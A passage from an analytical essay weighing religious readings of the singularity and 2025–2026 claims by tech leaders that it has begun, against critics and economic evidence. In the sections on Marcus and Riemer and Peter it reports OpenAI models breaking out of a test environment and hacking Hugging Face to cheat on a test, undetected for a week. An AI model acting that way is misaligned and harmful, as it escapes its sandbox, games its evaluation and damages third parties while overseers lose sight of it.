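Both men told their readers that many of them would live to see the change. Only some accounts of the singularity share the rapture's suddenness. Lindsey's rapture comes almost without warning, and Vinge thought the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye", which is close to St Paul's "in the twinkling of an eye". Kurzweil, by contrast, drew progress as smoothly rising curves.

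Of the religious parallels, the division into the saved and the lost fits the singularity worst. In his principles, Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea that a person's ideology would decide their fate, because he expected forces so large that differences between individuals would hardly matter. He thought everyone might live forever or everyone might die, regardless of what they believed.

The blog post *Future of AI 5* (2016) describes "Singularism" as a faith with prophets and a day of judgement. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies Geraci's reading to present-day talk about AI, including predictions that superintelligence will kill everyone. The philosopher John Gray argued more broadly in *Black Mass* (2007) that modern revolutionary movements inherited from Christianity the hope that history will end in a perfect world. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he criticised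 Kurzweil's Singularity as an echo of the same hope.

These critics make at least one of three claims, each of which needs a different reply: that the belief comes from religion, that people hold it without enough evidence, or that it resembles earlier prophecies that failed.

### Religious origins

The claim about origins is plausible for Kurzweil and Moravec. Geraci supports it by comparing the West with Japan, where Shinto allows for sacred power in objects as well as people. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced early industrial robots, and popular Japanese books tended to treat robots as companions rather than as a way to escape the body. Two cultures are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that religion affects which stories people tell about machines.

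The resemblance to religion doesn't show that stories about the singularity are false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest. Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but in the 1960s astronomers found radiation left over from that early state. Geraci says that the promises of Apocalyptic AI matter socially whether or not they are plausible. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, whom Eden lists among those who see the singularity as a religious idea, suggests that fear of death attracts people to it. She adds that this fear doesn't refute the idea, any more than it refutes ordinary religion.

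The idea's origins are still a reason to check the arguments carefully. Someone who badly wants to live for ever may too easily accept a prediction that the singularity will come soon. But this suspicion applies mainly to promises of immortality. Neither Good's argument for an intelligence explosion nor the economists' growth models involve escaping the body or raising the dead.

### Belief without evidence

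Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) go further in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, arguing that the belief is fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith without support from either reason or observation. They reached this conclusion by considering how people can justify belief in important but unseen things, such as miracles. A longer version, written with Paul Bello, makes clear that they weren't predicting that the Singularity won't happen. A belief can turn out to be true even if the person had no good reason to be confident in it, as when someone guesses a lottery number correctly.

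One of their arguments concerns Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. If human minds can do computations that no ordinary computer can, they argue, machines built on ordinary computers may never match them. The premise is therefore uncertain, and Chalmers's argument is no stronger than that premise. Michael Anissimov, then at the Singularity Institute, replied that they had given no evidence that human minds have this power. His reply is a good one, because a premise can be uncertain and still well supported, and practical forecasts are almost never certain.

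They also complained that nobody had explained how a superhuman machine would differ from a human-level one. Vinge answered by imagining a machine that could pass for a human in conversation and was then made to run much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected real superintelligence to involve much more than speed. He also argued that planning shouldn't require certainty, and that people should prepare for several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

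Whether belief goes beyond the evidence depends on the type of singularity and on how confident the believer is.

| Claim | Best support | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Technology keeps accelerating | Nearly a century of figures on the cost of computing | That cheaper computing will transform human life by 2045 |
| An intelligence explosion will follow automated research | Central estimates of r above 1, and faster progress at Anthropic | That each improvement will keep bringing the next one sooner |
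| Economic growth will explode | Models in which machines replace nearly all workers | That machines will do so, since output shows no explosion yet |
| The future will be unpredictable | The difficulty of guessing a stronger player's moves | That nobody could predict anything at all |
| Superintelligence will fix the future | Reliable ways to copy information | That the machines' goals won't drift |

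The charge of fideism against belief in an intelligence explosion was fairer in 2011 than it is now, because AI systems then did almost none of the research that produces new AI. Anyone certain that an explosion will occur is still going beyond the evidence. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustained acceleration from software alone at about 50%, which does not obviously go beyond the evidence.

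Living for ever as software has the weakest support, because better computers wouldn't settle whether an uploaded copy was the same person. Proudfoot uses a familiar puzzle about identity. If engineers made two copies of someone, the copies would be two people, so they could not both be the original. But whether one copy is the original shouldn't depend on whether another exists, so a single copy would seem to be only a copy too. Some philosophers reject this reasoning or think that survival doesn't require identity.

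### When the date passes

Lindsey's period of about 40 years ended around 1988. The first Christians also expected the dead to rise within a few decades. Cole-Turner observes that when a dated prediction fails, people may give up the schedule but keep the broader faith. He leaves open whether the same will happen with the singularity. Good's date of 2000 has already passed, and Vinge's range ends in 2030.

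A missed date should reduce confidence, but how much depends on the original forecast. Suppose that in 2000 someone thought a singularity had a 50% chance of occurring by 2100, with each decade equally likely, and would otherwise never occur. If it had not occurred by 2030, their estimate should fall to 41%, and by 2090 to 9%. Someone who had placed the whole 50% before 2030 should give up the theory that year. Moving the date each time while remaining just as confident is a better sign of faith than religious-sounding language, because it shows that the believer is no longer learning from what happens.

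Some proponents, however, have made their claims easier to test. Vinge published a list of signs to expect if he was wrong, and Kurzweil has kept his predicted date of 2045 for two decades.

A forecast that sounds like prophecy can be partly right. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs that devastate the world's cities and lead the survivors to found a world government. Governments had atomic bombs 31 years later, but there is still no world government. Failed prophecies are therefore a reason to be cautious about predicted dates and promises of salvation, but they don't justify dismissing a new technology.

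### "Geek religion" and killer robots

Proponents have long objected to the religious label. In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky complained about a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, which he called apocalyptism. In his account, someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article, learns none of the three schools' arguments, and concludes that some nerds expect a huge unspecified event and that "it's geek religion". He is right that this doesn't challenge any particular premise. But his complaint doesn't answer Geraci, who read Kurzweil and Moravec closely, or the Bringsjords, who examined Chalmers's premises.

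Eden separates scientific hypotheses about the singularity from what he calls "pulp" singularities, such as the robot uprising in the *Terminator* films. The machines in those films hate people, but serious writers worry more about indifferent machines that harm people while pursuing something else. The distinction helps answer critics, who often attack a film's plot and assume they have refuted the hypothesis. However, the line between theory and fiction is less clear than Eden suggests. Vinge wrote both, and Geraci found that science fiction made uploading familiar to many readers.

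Another reply, from an earlier version of the Alignment Forum entry, is that Singularitarians have no binding text, need no mystical beliefs, and don't reward believers or punish non-believers. This is a fair defence against the charge that the movement is a church, but it doesn't answer the comparison between its story and religious ones, because people can repeat a religious story without belonging to a religious organisation. The anthropologist Beth Singler describes communities that deride religion while returning to its themes. Cannon's *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) argues that the singularity isn't itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

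### Why prophecies need a last day

A promise of salvation would be worth much less if people could lose it again. In Lindsey's account, for example, some people rebel after a thousand years of peace, so Christ destroys the old world and makes a new one. Only people without a sinful nature will live there, so nobody will be able to undo this ending.

A model of technological change doesn't need a point of no return, but writers often add one when they describe it. Kurzweil's curves have no special date, but his definition of the Singularity requires an irreversible change. Cole-Turner notes that the Singularity isn't the last stage of Kurzweil's history, since intelligence would continue to spread from one region of the universe to another.

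Eden similarly adds irreversibility without arguing for it. None of the three parts of his formula implies that people couldn't turn back, but he explains the discontinuity by comparing it to an event horizon, which he calls "a point of no return".

Cole-Turner quotes Michael Zimmerman's suggestion that writing "Singularity" with a capital gives the event an almost sacred dimension. The capital may also make "the Singularity" sound like one event on one day, as "the Second Coming" does. But historians capitalize "the Industrial Revolution" and still describe a process that took decades, so the capital letter can't have much effect by itself.

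A reader can test whether irreversibility comes from the argument or only from the story by leaving out the momentous day and seeing what would still prevent a return. Nothing in Kurzweil's growth curves would. In the argument for lock-in, rulers with automated armies and machines whose goals never changed could still prevent a return, even if they had gained control too gradually for anyone to name the day.

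## How to judge claims that the singularity has begun

Since 2025 the heads of several technology companies have announced that the singularity has begun, and two of them dated its start to 1 January 2026. People can check such an announcement only if they know which type of singularity it refers to, because each type would have different signs.

| Type | What people would observe if it had begun | What would count against it | Could it occur without the others? |
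|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Progress in many fields speeds up year after year, in units that people chose beforehand | Only a few fields speed up, or progress jumps once and then stays steady | Yes, if people made discoveries faster with tools that didn't improve themselves |
| Superintelligence | AI outperforms the best people at practically every intellectual task | People are still better at important tasks | Yes, if AI improved steadily until it passed the best people |
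| Intelligence explosion | Each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, without faster growth in staff or chips | Doubling times stay the same or lengthen after AI takes over most of the research | Yes, if slow factories held back the rest of the economy |
| Economic singularity | Growth in world output passes 5%, 10% and 20% a year and keeps rising | Growth rises once and levels off | Yes, with robots no cleverer than ordinary workers |
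| Event horizon | Forecasts fail in many subjects, and so do the models that replace them | Forecasters can still see about as far ahead as before | Yes, wars and revolutions have come close in slow-growing economies |

None of these signs would show that people had passed a point of no return. Showing that would require separate evidence about what stops them from turning back.

Rising real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) might also be an early warning sign of an economic singularity. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow and build, so rates should rise before output does. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports a rule of thumb from the economist Basil Halperin that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors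 expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%.

Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, but they were below zero then, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major AI releases. For the next five years, he forecasts something like the dot-com boom, but "twice as fast and twice as hard". The test measures what investors expect, so it would give no warning of a boom they did not foresee.

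### Three cases in which the types come apart

Suppose an AI company's software becomes a thousand times more efficient within a year, with each doubling faster than the last. Outside the company, it still takes years to build a chip factory or test a drug, and there are few robots. Over the next five years, the software comes to do a fifth of the economy's work at almost no cost and leaves the rest unchanged. If every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. That adds about 4.6 percentage points a year to growth for five years, after which the extra growth stops. The company's engineers would have seen an intelligence explosion, even though economists would have seen only a temporary rise in growth.

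An economic boom could also come from robots without superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Sam Altman imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots by conventional methods. Those robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots. Each one needs only the skills of a miner, a driver or a factory worker. If their number doubles every two years, a million robots become a billion in 20 years.

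Such growth, at about 41% a year, would be exponential, so it wouldn't be an economic singularity of either type. But suppose human engineers kept improving the robots, so that each doubling took 10% less time than the last. There would be a billion robots after 13 years, and the formula would give an infinite number after 20. The economy would be on course for a singularity until it ran short of metal or energy, even if no machine was cleverer than the engineers.

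The future can also become hard to predict while growth is slow. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 1.8% a year between 1913 and 1950, slightly more slowly than in the four decades before. Yet hardly anyone in 1913 foresaw two world wars and the end of the Russian, German, Austrian and Ottoman empires. AI might have a similar effect if it made propaganda and cyberattacks very cheap but did little to help people build houses or grow food. It might be impossible to predict who would govern a country in five years, even if its economy were still growing by 2% a year.

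### An event horizon on a smooth curve

Altman's essay begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He later writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit", and that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is a fair description of exponential growth, but an exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, so its shape gives no reason to place an event horizon in 2025 rather than 1985 or 2045.

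People could still pass a point of no return on a smooth curve, as the first farmers did, if something other than the curve kept them from going back. Altman doesn't identify anything that would. He recommends first solving the alignment problem, by finding a way to guarantee that AI acts on what people really want in the long term. The next step he recommends is making superintelligence cheap and widely available, within limits that society decides. In giving this advice, he assumes that the most important choices are still open.

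Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. This objection is about how the change will end, which is a separate question from whether it has begun.

In the essay, Altman also expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" and thought 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The forecast for 2026 looks right, since AI has produced new results in mathematics this year. This is a problem for reading "event horizon" as the point past which the future is unpredictable, because Altman claimed to be past the horizon and then seems to have correctly predicted what would happen next.

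Altman made a stronger claim on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A year earlier, he had described a gradual process in which no single moment stood out.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had said much the same in January. Electrek (2026) quotes him as saying "we have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity". He also said on the podcast *Moonshots* that the singularity is "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026). By LaPresse's account, he meant the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence.

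Of all the speakers, Musk claims most directly that nobody can go back. His evidence is that AI is growing exponentially through better algorithms, chips and data. That doesn't support the claim, because people could still stop supplying the chips, for instance.

Some weeks later Musk applied the word to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. His point about the Sun is true, but it was also true in 1900, so it shows how much room there is for growth without showing whether growth has changed.

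Electrek points out that Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. His record is a good reason to discount his dates, but it isn't evidence about how AI will develop.

### The era that we're in

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more cautious claim in May 2026. He ended more than two hours of product announcements at Google's annual conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor afterwards that the word, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". By that definition, the singularity has begun no matter what the evidence shows.

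He put it better later that month at Stanford University, where he said he expects people to realise in ten years that they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). This is a forecast that people can judge in 2036. He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that means roughly a decade.

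Hassabis's image suits his view, since someone in the foothills hasn't reached the mountain and can still turn back. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) reports that he said the coming decade leaves humanity with "little margin for error". That warning would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

### A bend in Stripe's figures

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote in Stripe's letter to investors (2026), dated 19 August, that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter, and a spokesperson confirmed to Payments Dive that it was authentic.

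The Collisons call the word "singularity" "fuzzy" and distance themselves from prophecies of a new age. They say they saw "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies, and decided to take it seriously. They evidently mean a sharp upward bend, not the inflection point of an S-curve.

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) includes further figures provided by Stripe and cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census Bureau data.

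| What changed | By how much | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's net revenue in the first half of 2026 | Up 41% on a year earlier | Stripe won customers from rivals |
| New sign-ups to Stripe | Up 50%, its biggest jump ever | AI agents that set up businesses chose Stripe |
| Companies formed through Atlas, a Stripe service | More than doubled | Founders used Atlas instead of a lawyer |
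| Revenue of the median new customer | 50% higher than for 2025's new customers at the same stage | More of the new customers were AI companies |
| One-person firms | Up 20% since 2025 | People who couldn't find jobs worked for themselves |

The Collisons acknowledge part of this problem, writing that businesses on Stripe grow faster than the economy partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Its customers include 88% of the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI companies, so Stripe's figures would rise steeply in an AI boom even if the rest of the economy did not grow.

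A single company's growth can be a misleading guide to overall growth. Atlas has doubled the number of incorporations it handles, and now accounts for just over a quarter of all new incorporations in Delaware, where many American start-ups register. For every 100 Delaware incorporations today, Atlas handles about 25, up from about 12.5 before the doubling. If the other 75 stayed the same, the total rose from 87.5 to 100, or about 14%. If some founders merely switched to Atlas, the total rose by less.

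A break on 1 January is also hard to find in Stripe's growth. Stripe reported that the total volume of its customers' payments grew by 34% in 2025. The 41% figure is for net revenue, so comparing the two doesn't show how much growth has sped up, but Stripe was clearly growing very fast before the date the brothers chose.

The Nasdaq institute's data cover many more firms than Stripe's. The institute found that the number of new companies with more than one person stayed roughly flat, and it attributes the rise in one-person firms to AI agents that let people do without employees. This explanation is plausible, and such a shift would be an important change in how people work. However, a rise in new businesses does not by itself show that a singularity has begun. Applications to start American businesses also rose by about half between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic.

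The most dramatic number in the letter comes from OpenRouter, a service that connects software to AI models from many companies, which Stripe was buying. The amount of text OpenRouter handled had grown by 9% a week since the start of the year, doubling about every eight weeks. At that rate it would grow 88-fold in a year. But growth at a constant weekly rate is exponential, however high the rate is.

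The Collisons also ask readers to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, the economy would reach that size in roughly 78 years without a singularity.

Elsewhere in the letter, the Collisons write that the world is "becoming harder to predict", which is Vinge's milder claim. They also write that "nothing is foreordained" about whether AI will bring unemployment or concentrate power, and promise to help "keep the road open" for small businesses. So they do not claim that the change is irreversible.

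ftav's *the silicon god delusion*, a hostile response, accuses them of "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". That is unfair to the passage about the singularity, because the brothers admit that the term is vague and give an example of what they observed. A fairer complaint is that they chose a very large word for a bend in business trends. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen* suggests that the Collisons write for readers who follow technology closely, but that most people probably still raised their eyebrows at this passage.

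### Science too fast to follow

Jack Clark gave the most careful definition in "Inside the Event Horizon", a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He described the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He thinks 2026 has brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", according to the text in his newsletter (*Import AI 477*, 2026).

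Clark quotes Vinge, but the two define the singularity differently. Vinge's singularity begins when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Clark's requires only that AI greatly speed up progress, which tools less intelligent than a good scientist might do. Evidence that the singularity has begun by Clark's definition may therefore not show that it has begun by Vinge's.

His evidence comes from several fields. AI has proposed solutions to old problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, which carries a million-dollar prize. Biologists have used it to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, some already in trials. In robotics, it can increasingly operate laboratory equipment on its own. He thinks these advances could end the long period in which ideas have become harder to find.

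These examples show that AI can contribute to science, but his definition concerns the speed of science as a whole. To show that science has sped up, one would need figures such as how many new drugs succeed each year or how fast batteries improve.

Clark also says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which suggests that producing ten times as much code speeds up progress by much less than that.

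Mathematics is Clark's best case. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, and Kahn reports that they address more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs, so people have fallen behind in this field for now. But mathematics may be a poor guide to sciences such as biology, where computers can't check the answers.

The lecture's title doesn't fit Clark's advice, because nobody can escape from inside an event horizon, yet he told the IMF that people could share in AI's benefits if they prepared for it. On a panel the day before, he compared AI to a Formula 1 race at night in cars that might not have brakes. He added that if the world takes the problem seriously, "we are going to be able to get our arms around it", according to KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026).

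Asianet Newsable reports that Clark said in the lecture that governments have a "small number of years" to act. So in his view, any point of no return is still ahead.

### What the critics dispute

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the claims soon after Altman's podcast in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complaining that none of the speakers had defined the term. This is fair to Altman, who never defines a singularity in his essay, but less fair to Musk and Hassabis, who had each offered a loose definition. Stripe and Clark gave their definitions after Marcus wrote.

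Marcus therefore tried several definitions himself and found that none applied. The merger of people and computers that Kurzweil expected hasn't happened, and people can still look ahead. Machines haven't brought an age of abundance, and some companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring people again. The rehiring is evidence against an economic singularity, which would require machines to replace workers almost everywhere. It is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because AI could be speeding up its own development while handling customer service poorly.

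To judge claims under Good's definition, Marcus uses a list of ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Roytburg's examples from the list include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. In July Marcus thought AI could do at most two of the ten. OpenAI has since released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, so that count may be out of date. The list is a reasonable test of superintelligence but a poor test of whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because a machine could improve AI without being able to write a good screenplay.

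Marcus also says that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. His example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the platform to try to cheat on the test. Marcus points out that a person launched the test, and that a physical firewall or OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack.

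Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of AI would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Marcus and Jackson are right that OpenAI did not lose control permanently. But a company has to notice a problem before it can switch off the models causing it. OpenAI later said that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that it did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July. The week's delay mattered little because these models couldn't survive on their own, but a similar delay could matter a great deal with more capable ones.

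### No single ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to the idea that machines are catching up with people. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), they argue that "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that a child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

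The objection that intelligence has no single scale is a strong one against Musk's talk of surpassing human intelligence, which doesn't say at what. But Good's definition doesn't need a single scale, because it requires a machine to surpass everyone at every intellectual task. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best however the events are weighted, and such a machine would likewise be superintelligent however people weighted the tasks. No such machine exists, so the objection is effective against claims about today's AI but doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

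Riemer and Peter also argue that today's AI can't improve itself. A model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) stay fixed after training, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. They are right about how these models work, but recursive self-improvement doesn't require a model to change its own parameters. A model that designs and trains a better successor would be enough. They also point out that people still start and direct each round of training. This point is more important, because those people can decline to start the next round.

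### Huang's denial and everyone's interests

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. In July he told Axios that it is "complete nonsense" to say AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). He urged policymakers not to base AI restrictions on scenarios that haven't happened.

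That is sensible advice for harms that people could repair afterwards. But policymakers have to judge scenarios of irreversible harm in advance, because nobody can undo the harm once it happens.

In September Huang announced that GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI, his third such declaration by Fortune's count. This doesn't contradict his view of the singularity, because a machine could match people without setting off an intelligence explosion. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that this remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a business.

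Huang's positions suit a company that sells chips, since customers want powerful AI and regulation might reduce their orders. The other speakers have interests too. Musk spoke in January as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Altman and Clark each help run a company that needs investors to believe in rapid progress. The Collisons used their letter to announce Stripe's largest acquisition, an AI business, and to explain why they see an advantage in staying private. Marcus also had a bet on what AI would be able to do.

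A financial interest in AI doesn't make a claim false, and people who profit from AI disagree about whether the singularity has begun. The Collisons spent a great deal of Stripe's money on their belief, which suggests they hold it sincerely. But financial interests are a good reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, such as Census figures, than to a company's figures about itself.

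### Which definitions the evidence meets

| Definition | Who relies on it | Does the evidence of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The present era | Hassabis | Yes, but it would do so in any era |
| A sharp upward bend in business trends | The Collisons | Yes for Stripe and for one-person firms, but not for the whole economy |
| Science too fast for people to follow | Clark | In mathematics, for now, but nobody has shown it for science as a whole |
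| An intelligence explosion | Altman, who sees a "larval" form of self-improvement | Not yet |
| Superintelligence | Musk | No |
| An economic singularity | None of them says that one has begun | No |
| A future that nobody can predict | The Collisons, in a mild form | No in the strong form, and perhaps in the mild one |

The conclusion that the singularity has not begun is least secure for an intelligence explosion, because progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up, though nobody has shown that the acceleration sustains itself. A year of good measurements could change that conclusion. Changing it for superintelligence would also require AI to stop failing at tasks that experienced people can do, such as some of the debugging that GPT-6 fails at.

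None of the speakers has shown that people have passed a point of no return. Musk says they have but doesn't explain what would prevent a return. Altman and Clark use the image of an event horizon, but they recommend choices that people could make only if they hadn't crossed one. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, thinks AI is advancing unusually fast but sees no evidence of a "runaway cycle beyond human control".

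Bostrom may be right that people could cross such a line without noticing, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove they haven't. But OpenAI shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, and later paused training and shelved a new model, which shows that people at the leading companies can still stop what they started. Szczerba suggests that business owners ask what evidence would show their systems becoming autonomous faster than their controls improve. The equivalent evidence for a claim that nobody can turn back would be repeated failed attempts to shut down an AI system.
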